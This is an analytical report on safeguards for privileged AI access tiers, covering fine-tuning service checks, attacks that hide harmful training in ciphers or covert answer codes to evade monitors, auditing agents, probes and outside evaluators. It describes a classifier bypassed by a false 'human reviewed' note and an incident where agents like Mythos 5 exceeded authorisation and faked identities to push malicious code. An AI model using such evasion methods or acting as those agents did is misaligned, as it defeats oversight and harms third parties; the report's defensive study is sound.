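EFS could help in some cases because keeping records in the customer's storage is easier to reconcile with secrecy rules than sending them to Anthropic. The customers Anthropic consulted included public-sector organisations. But the platforms on its September list are commercial services such as Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, with no separate classified or government-only deployments named. Even a small amount of metadata leaving such a deployment might be unacceptable.

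A government could instead let an independent government body, such as an inspector general with the right clearances, examine the logs and test the monitoring. That body could publish the number of tests and the share of simulated misuse that the monitoring detected, without revealing any prompts. The developer would still not see individual cases, but outsiders would have some evidence of how well the agency's safeguards work.

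## What is known about safeguards on fine-tuning services?

Customers with zero data retention use the same model as everyone else, but fine-tuning customers use a variant with different weights. A variant trained on the insurer's old claims letters may refuse less than the original, and so may one trained by a criminal posing as an insurer.

A fine-tuning service can protect itself by screening the training data, testing the finished variant before the customer can use it, and filtering and monitoring the variant's traffic afterwards.

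### How Microsoft checks a fine-tuned model

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

1. The customer uploads training examples, and software looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories.
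2. If the data pass, Microsoft trains the variant.
3. Microsoft simulates conversations with the variant and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same four kinds. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the variant, and again learns which categories caused the failure.
4. If the variant passes, the customer can start using it. Providers may put content filters around it at this stage, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, note with reference to Microsoft's documentation.

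Customers can't change the thresholds, whatever content filters they have set up. They also can't avoid the test by pausing a job early, because Microsoft requires a safety evaluation before they can use the partly trained model.

The main weakness in this description is that none of the four categories covers hacking, so a variant that had become willing to write ransomware might pass. Microsoft's description also omits the thresholds and the share of variants that fail. Microsoft keeps only the evaluation's verdict and doesn't store the training data for this purpose. That protects the insurer's letters, but it would make it harder to find out later why a dangerous variant passed.

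OpenAI's own service tests finished variants more broadly, in the 13 categories listed in its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. One category, "illicit", covers instructions for illegal acts and so may include some hacking. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a variant that falls short in any of them. The guide doesn't give the pass marks, and it advises customers to run their own evaluations too.

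Both companies tell customers which categories failed. An honest insurer needs this information to fix its data, but an attacker can use it to learn what to disguise better next time.

### Which models can customers fine-tune?

Most of the models that customers can fine-tune are older ones. The Google and Anthropic rows below describe late 2025 and come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Either company may since have changed which models it offers for fine-tuning.

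| Service | Models | Who can train new variants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Recent fine-tuning customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-5, o4-mini and models from other developers | Azure customers |
| Google (late 2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Customers of its Vertex AI cloud service |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock (late 2025) | Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock customers |

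OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI says existing fine-tuned models will keep working until their base models shut down, which is on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The company's timeline gives no reason for the closure, so we can't treat the closure as evidence that the safeguards failed.

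Microsoft plans to offer fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI, allowing training of GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use of the resulting variants until October 2027. A customer whom OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to train the same model on Azure, where the checks are different. Published attacks on OpenAI's service don't show whether Microsoft's checks would have stopped them.

The age of these models limits the harm. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so even a variant that refuses nothing is much less useful to an attacker than Astra or Mythos would be. This is a version of the "inability" argument, and it is probably the best defence of current fine-tuning services. It was weaker for Google in late 2025, because the Future of Life Institute treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's frontier model. It is also weaker for GPT-5, for which Microsoft (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning,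 which trains a model by scoring its attempts instead of giving it answers to copy.

The attacks reported in the 2026 system cards for Fable, GPT-5.6 and Astra targeted the developers' own versions of the models, and none of these models appears in the table. The system cards relevant to fine-tuning are those for models that customers can train. A useful card would give the share of harmful requests that the model refuses after each of several standard fine-tunes, with and without the service's filters.

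### Early attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Some of the best-known results are now history. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from a Stanford University institute, summarises experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The researchers tried three kinds of training data:

- Ten openly harmful examples made both models answer most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples didn't cover. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them cost less than $0.20.
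- Between 10 and 100 examples that moderation tools didn't flag, and that taught the models to be more obedient, also removed many refusals.
- Popular datasets with no harmful purpose weakened the refusals too, but less.

The broad effect of so few examples suggests that the models already contained the information about weapons and malware, and that the training removed their tendency to refuse requests for it.

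*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for GPT-4, in which another team used 340 harmful examples to remove the model's refusals.

OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026 (*Deprecations*). Its checks have also changed. By early 2025, OpenAI was rejecting datasets with too many examples that broke its policies, and it now also tests the finished model. Someone who uploaded openly harmful examples today would have to get past both checks, so the 20-cent attack is weak evidence about current services.

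The second kind of data is more relevant because it was designed to pass screening. Most later attacks have taken the same approach, and newer models have also been vulnerable. According to the 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning could make nearly all the models they tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with harmful requests.

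### How harmless training weakens refusals

A customer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's answers look more like the customer's examples. Every request in the insurer's letters gets a full and helpful answer, so training on them never rewards the model for refusing. The changes that improve the model's letters may therefore also weaken its refusals.

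Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured the effect on two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained each on two general-purpose datasets of 14,624 questions and answers, with no safety-related questions in either. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines chance elements such as the order of examples), and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests and recorded the share that each model fulfilled.

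Both models fulfilled substantially more harmful requests after training on either dataset. To find out why, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This version was much less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from content or formatting that is new to the model, rather than from the training procedure.

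The scores also varied by chance. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% (about 40 more requests) with another, although the data and settings were identical. Even when the researchers tested the same variant repeatedly, its scores generally varied more than the original model's.

This is a problem for any service that tests a variant once and compares its score with a pass mark. If the pass mark lay between those two results, chance would determine whether the variant passed. A customer who failed could run the same job again in the hope of passing. A service could reduce the problem by testing each variant several times and treating repeated submissions of the same data as one attempt.

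These figures come from small models that the researchers trained themselves, without a provider's checks, so they are not estimates for GPT-4.1 or Gemini. Some of Llama's answers also counted as compliance even though their content was essentially harmless.

Still, the variation helps explain why a system card can give only limited information about this tier. General access involves one released model, which a developer can test for weeks, but a fine-tuning service produces a new model for each job. A good result for the insurer's model is weak evidence about a law firm's. Microsoft mentions hundreds of customers with fine-tuned versions in a post about GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. No developer could give each of those the attention that Anthropic gave Fable, so developers have to rely mostly on automated checks.

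### Why checks on single examples fall short

Davies and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that "pointwise" automated checks can't work well enough, however good the software becomes. These common checks judge one training example, or one exchange with the finished model, at a time.

Fine-tuning lets an attacker teach a model a code that can't be seen in any single training example. Each example pairs an acceptable request with an ordinary answer, and the model learns only from the pattern across the examples which ordinary answer stands for which forbidden one. Similarly, two friends might agree that a letter ending "Kind regards" means yes and a letter ending "Best wishes" means no. A censor who reads one letter finds nothing wrong with it, because the message depends on an agreement that isn't in the letter.

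We can state the argument more precisely. Let *x* be one exchange of a kind that the provider permits. In the ideal case for the attacker, anyone who doesn't know the code would find *x* equally likely to come from an attacker or an honest customer:

*P*(*x* | attacker) = *P*(*x* | honest customer)

A pointwise check is a rule that flags a fixed set of exchanges. Its detection rate is the probability that an attacker's exchange is in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that an honest customer's exchange is. If attackers and honest customers are equally likely to produce each exchange, the two rates are equal. A rule that caught 90% of the attacker's exchanges would also flag 90% of similar exchanges from honest customers. Better software wouldn't help, because a single exchange doesn't contain the information needed to tell attackers from honest customers.

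Davies and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The provider allows some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the task itself is harmless. A website that uses a model to sort abusive messages sends such requests all day.
- The model has several natural ways to answer such requests, and these recur across many questions.

The second assumption holds for almost any chatbot. A provider could try to make the first assumption false by banning harmful text altogether, but it would lose customers in content moderation and translation. Banning harmful text only from the training data is not enough. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o was trained without any harmful text and still answered more than 96% of the test questions about explosives correctly when no monitor was on. It answered 69% to 80% of the questions about copyright violation correctly.

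The main experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and multiple-choice questions on the same two subjects. The researchers built two versions of their attack, and both got past OpenAI's screening. They also built two monitors, one for policy violations and one for suspicious exchanges. They compared their attacks with two older ones that hide content in a cipher or in lines of poetry. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave a correct, unblocked answer about explosives.

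| Attack | No added monitor | Both added monitors |
|---|---|---|
| New attack, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| New attack, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Older attack, cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% |
| Older attack, poetry | 90.2% | 34.4% |

The older attacks lose most of their effectiveness because ciphers and odd poems look strange. The new attacks look normal, and the researchers attribute the few times they were blocked to mistakes by the monitors.

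The score of 98.4% is less alarming than it may seem, because the test had only 61 questions on explosives and the researchers had kept questions on which several models already agreed about the answer. The score therefore shows that an attacker can get forbidden information out of the model, but not that this information is good enough to build an effective bomb. An attacker also learns very little from the model's choice among four options. The researchers describe how the method might produce free text but didn't test this. They don't consider the method the most practical attack available, and they don't think publishing it increases the risk in the short term.

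The argument also doesn't apply to checks that compare many examples. Davies and colleagues showed that an attacker could make such comparisons harder by using more variations for each answer, but didn't prove that they must fail. The result is best read as a reason to examine whole datasets and patterns of use. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing rest on the same idea, since each of the five requests from the thief at the insurer was also harmless on its own.

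### An AI agent that audits the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tried a check of this broader kind in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025). They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate the danger of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent could read training examples, compare the two models' answers to its questions, and run a standard set of harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it noticed in the data, for instance by writing them in a cipher that the examples seemed to teach.

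The researchers tested the agent on variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they had made through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks, all of which had got past the existing defences:

- two that taught the model to drop its refusals when it received a particular kind of instruction
- two that hid harmful material in a code, one of which looked like ordinary English
- one that mixed 1% harmful examples into otherwise harmless data
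- one that trained the model on insecure computer code, which can make its behaviour worse in unrelated areas
- one that hid the effect of such code behind a trigger phrase
- one that used only number sequences written by a misbehaving model, which can pass on its tendencies.

Five other variants were harmless. They included a model trained on protein data and one trained on Kashmiri.

The agent audited each of the 13 variants 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that ended in a correct alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

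| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Standard harmful requests missed most of the attacks (first row), because many of the variants behave well until someone asks in the way the attacker intended. The tests that services run on finished variants may therefore miss such attacks too. The agent did much better when it could read the data and adapt its questions to it. With all tools, it detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, though it rarely caught the one based on number sequences.

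The main result is a 56.2% detection rate with 1% false alarms. The false alarm rate is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so 1% is a single audit. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 5%, but they weren't fully independent, since they covered only five models. With all tools, allowing that one false alarm raises the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%.

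Even if its reported results hold, the agent would leave a provider with a lot of work. If ten of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, it would catch about six of them and also flag about 100 honest customers. Some of those false alarms might be useful, because benign fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The researchers found that the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful.

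The protection a 56.2% detection rate gives depends on what happens after an alarm. An attacker who can submit three jobs despite alarms has about an 82% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.562<sup>3</sup>), if the audits are independent. If the provider closes the account after the first alarm and the attacker can't easily open another, the chance stays near 44%. Customer checks therefore matter for fine-tuning too, even though they don't change the model.

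An attacker might also target the auditing agent, for example by planting text in the training data that tells it to ignore what it finds. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed. They don't consider the agent ready for production use. They ran it on Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made that model refuse to work with ciphers and with material about biological and chemical weapons.

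### Monitoring the variant from the inside

Another weakness of coded attacks is that the model has to be able to interpret the code. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that uses this weakness. A probe, like the one that guards Fable, reads the variant's internal activations during use. An outside filter may mistake a harmful question in cipher for nonsense or poetry, but the question's activations may still resemble those of other harmful questions.

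The researchers built a benchmark with seven successful cipher attacks and six harmless fine-tunes, plus 57 small ones on school and university subjects. They kept some ciphers, and some whole families of ciphers, out of the probe's training data to test whether it would recognise unfamiliar ones. The probe detected over 99% of the harmful material, with false-alarm rates that the researchers call low to moderate. It did better than both a separate AI model that looked for coded messages and the fine-tuned variant checking its own requests. Relying on the variant to check itself is also risky because the attacker has trained it.

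The probe's 99% detection rate is not directly comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%. The probe was tested only on ciphers and worked while the variant was answering, whereas the agent was tested on eight quite different attacks and had to decide before anyone used the variant. The probe was not trained on the attacks of Davies and colleagues, in which an ordinary answer carries the hidden meaning, and the researchers left that test for later.

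The benchmark also shows that an attacker needs a cipher that is hard for the provider to notice but easy for the model to learn. The researchers tried two ciphers that were more secure but dropped them because the model couldn't produce harmful answers in them after training.

A provider can also change the training itself. *Antibody* (2026) proposes preparing the model so that harmful examples have less effect, then giving suspicious examples less weight during the customer's training. In the researchers' own experiments, this reduced the damage from harmful data and improved performance on the customer's task. The method doesn't require the provider to catch every bad example, which is an advantage given the AISI result. But it still depends on recognising harmful examples to some degree, and examples that are harmless individually seem difficult for it to handle.

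These defences could work together because the altered training comes first, the agent audits the finished variant before release, and the probe runs during use. None of the studies tested such a combination against attackers who knew about all its parts.

### Why outsiders know more about this tier

Fine-tuning is the privileged tier with the most published attacks, mainly because outsiders could buy access. A university group needed only an account and a small budget, and OpenAI's service accepts datasets as small as ten examples. The same group would have had to become an approved customer to use Daybreak Red, or an enterprise to test whether it could hide an attack from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Fine-tuning researchers could also choose their own attacks and publish failures that the provider might have preferred not to disclose, though the law may not protect them.

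But this evidence ages quickly. Researchers can attack only the models offered for fine-tuning, which are mostly older, and their papers often appear when those models are close to retirement. Davies and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. Since May 2026, groups that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model have been unable to repeat the experiment on OpenAI's service. They could use Microsoft's service instead, but they would then be testing Microsoft's checks rather than OpenAI's.

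The published studies also contain little information about monitoring and enforcement. Researchers can report that a dataset passed screening and that the fine-tuned model answered harmful questions, but they usually can't tell whether the provider noticed or would later have closed a criminal's account. Providers have that information but don't include it in their fine-tuning guides.

The Future of Life Institute's indicator shows that eight developers differed in their approach to further training in late 2025. "Tamper-resistant" safeguards are designed to survive such training.

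| Developer | Weights of its main model | Customer fine-tuning listed | Safeguards noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | Claude 3 Haiku | Mitigations in place |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models | Mitigations in place for Gemini; none tamper-resistant on released Gemma models |
| OpenAI | Protected | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini | None noted for the service; none tamper-resistant on released gpt-oss models |
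| xAI | Protected | None | None tamper-resistant on the released Grok 1 |
| Alibaba | Protected | None | None tamper-resistant on released Qwen3 models |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Released | None | None tamper-resistant |

Stanford HAI's brief argued that fine-tuning services make closed models almost as risky as open ones. That was a fair description of the 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It fits less well for a service that screens data, tests each variant and can still shut it down after release. Anyone who downloads released weights can train them on any data, without the developer screening the data, testing or monitoring the model, or being able to shut it down.

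The Future of Life Institute's indicator is more useful for comparing what developers offer than for judging how well they protect it. The institute bases its "mitigations in place" entries for Google and Anthropic on pages published by Google and Amazon, not on the results of attacks. A service would get the same entry whether its screening stopped nearly every published attack or almost none. OpenAI's service has no such entry, even though OpenAI's guide describes tests in 13 categories.

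## What have outside evaluators been allowed to test?

Researchers could attack OpenAI's fine-tuning service because they could buy access to it. For most other privileged tiers, outside evaluators need the developer's permission. The developer then decides which version of the model they get, how long they can use it, and how much they learn about its safeguards.

The main government evaluators are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Developers work with them voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, signed agreements with both in August 2024, when both were still called "AI Safety Institute".

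### What the evaluators received

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company gave government testers. CAISI and AISI got early versions of the classifiers, and models with safeguards ranging from none to the full set. The testers could therefore develop an attack on an unprotected model and adapt it as Anthropic added each layer. Anthropic also shared details of the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses, the specific requests they should block, and live classifier scores.

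This access helped the testers find serious flaws. For instance, they got past a classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just patching them.

The table shows the access that evaluators had in some of the main tests of 2025 and 2026.

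| Evaluator and model | Configuration | Time | Inside information | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Early classifiers; models from unprotected to fully guarded | Repeated tests before and after release | Design, known weaknesses, classifier scores | Anthropic |
| CAISI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Launch version; version with fewer cyber refusals | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
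| AISI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | The same two versions for capability; cyber safeguards separately | Six hours to a universal jailbreak; total not given | Harmful test requests from OpenAI | OpenAI; AISI also published on capability |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Early Mythos 5 versions for capability; Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | Short window, still open at release | Not given | Anthropic, quoting AISI |
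| AISI, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Model with its safeguards | Several rounds | Policy wording, monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | OpenAI |
| Four private companies, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Interface that mirrors the product | Over a month from 3 June | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | OpenAI |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Cyber classifiers off, internet access on | 122 runs, including five other models | Not given | AISI |

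None of these evaluators is described as using a partner's account under a partner's conditions. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that CAISI's experts mostly worked with the launch version and switched to the version with fewer refusals when they met a refusal. They switched so they could measure the model's skill, rather than to test the kind of access that selected defenders later received through GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also refused less.

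In 2025, government testers also tested whole products. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, and AISI attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These are general-access products, so the tests don't show how well the same safeguards work for customers with special terms.

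METR, a non-profit, has mostly tested what AI systems can do by themselves. It tested OpenAI's o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic cited METR's tests to support its conclusion that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the company's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. Such tests help in judging how dangerous a model is, but they don't show whether a dishonest customer could get past its safeguards.

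The commercial red-teamers come closest to acting as attackers, because developers pay them to break the safeguards. Some have worked with OpenAI over many launches, so they already know its rules and systems, which makes a month of their work more valuable. This long relationship may also make them less likely to publish findings that would upset OpenAI, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

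Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had given a small group of "alpha testers" full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed for them before expanding access. These testers had the right configuration for testing safeguards on partner access, but their role was to use the model for defence. Unless OpenAI asked some of them to act as dishonest partners, we can learn little from their experience about how the company would stop a real one.

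### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI told the G7 in 2025 that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice largely to OpenAI. It has still published some unflattering results, including that AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round.

In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic prints several paragraphs on the findings in AISI's own words, including its caveats, while OpenAI summarises AISI's findings. Readers can better judge the caveats from the original text, even if the developer chose which text to print.

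AISI publishes more about capabilities than about specific safeguards. As of late October 2026, its blog listed posts on the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none devoted to AISI's attacks on the safeguards of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. AISI may discuss these attacks in longer reports, and it has good reason not to describe working jailbreaks in detail.

AISI publishes some attack methods. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems. A few months later, Trajectory Labs used the technique in its tests of Fable's safeguards. Publishing the method let another team try it on a new target, but also made it available to attackers.

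### What tests with classifiers off can show

Some of AISI's best-known results of 2026 come from tests in which nobody was trying to defeat a safeguard. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such test that went wrong. In July, the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capability, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access.

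In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3% of its 35. We shouldn't treat these as general rates of misbehaviour. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

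The test is relevant to partner access because it shows what a model may do when its classifiers are off, even if the user has no bad intentions. AISI warns that harm may arise when capable agents in a "privileged-access setting" exceed their authorisation. An honest security company should take this risk seriously when it gives Mythos a difficult task.

But the test provides very little evidence of how well the partner tier would withstand a malicious user. AISI was a trusted tester, so it did not have to get through a partner's customer checks under a false name. It also did not try to hide its activity from the developers' monitoring or measure how soon they would have closed a partner's account. Customer checks, monitoring and account closure are the main protections left when a partner's classifiers are off. AISI's September report on pre-release Astra has the same limitation.

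It's unclear how similar the configurations AISI tested were to those partners use. AISI says they are not commercially available, but Anthropic's cyber partners apparently also have their classifiers turned off. AISI may not count a programme for vetted partners as commercial availability, or it may have had fewer restrictions than partners do.

The incident might have provided accidental evidence about monitoring. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's post doesn't mention an alert from Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies may have exempted a government tester from their usual monitoring, or they may have noticed the activity and AISI's post left that out. If they monitored AISI as they would a partner, it would be useful to know whether anything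 in those three days raised an alarm.

### Fixes that evaluators could not verify

The clearest case is GPT-5.5. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them, including in longer tasks where the model acts by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave AISI another version to check, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked.

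OpenAI also ran red-teaming campaigns with other outside experts. It reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped those attacks, but it doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak, or a slightly altered version, would still have worked.

Replaying a known jailbreak can take only minutes, but showing that a new one would be hard to find takes much longer. The calculation used for Anthropic's bug bounty also applies here. If testers needed an average of six hours to find a jailbreak before the fix, and the fix made no difference, a six-hour retest would still find nothing about 37% of the time (*e*<sup>−1</sup>). To show with 95% confidence that the average had risen to at least 60 hours, testers would have to search for about 180 hours (60 × ln(20)) without finding one, which is four and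 a half working weeks for one person. By these rough figures, a developer that allows a few days for testing before launch may find out that its safeguards are weak, but it won't have time to confirm that a fix has made them strong.

The fix also has to apply to the right access tier. OpenAI doesn't specify in its card's summary of AISI's test which layers the updates changed. If the changes were mainly to the conversation monitor, they could have had less effect on customers with trusted access, because OpenAI used that monitor to block some advanced work only for users outside the programme. AISI would have needed to test the safeguards both with and without trusted access to find out.

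Before GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI worked to block AISI's latest jailbreaks of the model, but it doesn't report that AISI confirmed the final fixes. AISI was still developing its attack on Fable 5 when that model was released, so it could not have tested a fix for the finished attack beforehand.

### Where the limits on access come from

Some limits come from the launch schedule, because developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. Evaluators who start early have more time but may test a version that customers never get, while those who wait for the final version may have only a few days. AISI had both problems with Anthropic's June models, as the table shows.

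This is easier to solve for partner tiers than for general access. Without delaying the public release, a developer can give an evaluator the partner version for several weeks before admitting many partners, and let the evaluator continue testing afterwards.

Special interfaces also limit what evaluators can test. The one OpenAI gave private companies for GPT-5.6 is very useful for finding weaknesses in classifiers, but it leaves out much of what happens to real accounts. According to the GPT-5.6 card, accounts that pass certain risk thresholds can face a deeper automated review or a manual one. OpenAI may then tighten the account's blocks, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the user. An evaluator needs a realistic account, with a history and an identity, to test whether these steps happen soon enough.

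Evaluators also find it hard to study monitoring because it involves other people's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes arrangements with some API customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work. OpenAI either preserves their traffic when classifiers flag it as a severe cyber risk or shares threat information with them. An outside evaluator can't tell how well either arrangement works by sending requests from a test account. They would need to see the alerts and how staff responded, and the customers may not have agreed to let anyone else see them.

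This problem can be solved. AISI reported in July 2026 that its Control Red Team had tested internal monitors at frontier AI companies. These may not be the monitors that watch customers, but the work shows that companies can let outsiders attack a monitoring system. For a customer tier, a developer could show the evaluator only the alerts triggered by the evaluator's own simulated misuse.

Researchers without an agreement risk losing their accounts. OpenAI prohibits malicious cyber activity on all its products, and its automated systems may not be able to distinguish an attacker from a researcher imitating one. OpenAI permits and encourages responsible red teaming by good-faith researchers through its bug bounty, but this helps only if the bounty covers the product and type of attack they want to study. For instance, permission to look for jailbreaks may not cover lying to get through vetting.

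Confidentiality agreements can also limit what evaluators report after a test. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators not to publish the exact wording of a policy or live classifier scores, because these could help attackers. An agreement becomes a problem for readers if it also prevents evaluators from disclosing facts that would rarely help an attacker, such as which tier they tested, how long they had, or that the developer refused a request for a partner account.

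### Proposals for better access

Legal protection would make independent testing less risky for good-faith researchers. A developer would promise neither to sue researchers who followed published rules nor to permanently close their accounts. The rules could require researchers to use only their own data, stop once they had demonstrated a weakness, and report it privately. This would work well for general access and fine-tuning services, where researchers can get accounts on their own.

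A promise not to punish researchers would be less useful for vetted tiers, because it doesn't get them approved as partners. Testing the vetting itself also requires deception. Companies that hire people to test an office's security give them written permission in advance. A developer could do the same for someone who applies to its partner programme under a false identity, as long as the staff who review applications don't know about the test.

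In ordinary cybersecurity, coordinated flaw disclosure means that a researcher who finds a weakness tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. A software patch often removes a specific error, whereas a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. The same jailbreak may also work on another company's models, so telling only one developer may not be enough.

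A shared severity scale for jailbreaks would help companies decide which reports to deal with first. Anthropic has been working on a draft scale with its Glasswing partners, who use Mythos themselves. They know what defenders need, but they may prefer rules that restrict them less, so it would be sensible to involve evaluators who aren't customers too. Disclosure reports should also list the tiers on which a jailbreak works, because a minor weakness in Fable might be serious in a fine-tuned model with fewer trained refusals.

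Outsiders could check some evidence in a secure setting even if it is too sensitive to publish. A developer could let approved evaluators read full test reports, monitoring logs and records of rejected applications on its own computers. The evaluators could then publish a short conclusion without the details. Anthropic has shown government testers its known weaknesses and internal safeguard reports, which suggests that this is practical. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, so it matters who selected and paid them.

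Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside the company for months, with access similar to an employee's. They could follow a suspicious partner account from the first alert to the decision to close it, or check whether a fix for general access had also reached a cloud provider's copy of the model. They could also find gaps that nobody had thought to include in a formal test. But someone who works with the same colleagues every day may become reluctant to criticise them. To preserve some independence, another organisation should pay the evaluator, and the developer should be able to remove sensitive details, but not conclusions, from the evaluator's reports.

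### The security objection

Developers have good reason to worry about giving more people access to dangerous models, because every additional organisation with access to an unprotected version is another possible target for attackers. In its June card, Anthropic estimated that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted stored copies of the model, and monitored all its activity during internal use.

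AISI's July incident strengthens this objection. The institute is one of the most experienced evaluators, yet it had no monitoring designed to watch that evaluation as it ran. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the problem. It has since been adding stricter network controls and real-time monitoring, and it now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. Smaller evaluators may find it hard to afford similar protections.

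The objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of access than to others. To test a partner tier, an evaluator needs the same account that the developer already gives to partners, and perhaps some information about alerts, but not the model's weights or a version with every safeguard off. If a programme has 100 partners, adding one evaluator with equally good security increases the number of organisations with access by 1%. The evaluator will try to misuse the account, which a partner shouldn't do, but the developer can restrict the tests to simulated targets and monitor them closely.

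Giving an evaluator a large sample of partners' real conversations would be harder to justify, because the conversations could contain details of unfixed software flaws at banks or power companies. Simulated traffic would be less realistic but seems a better place to start.

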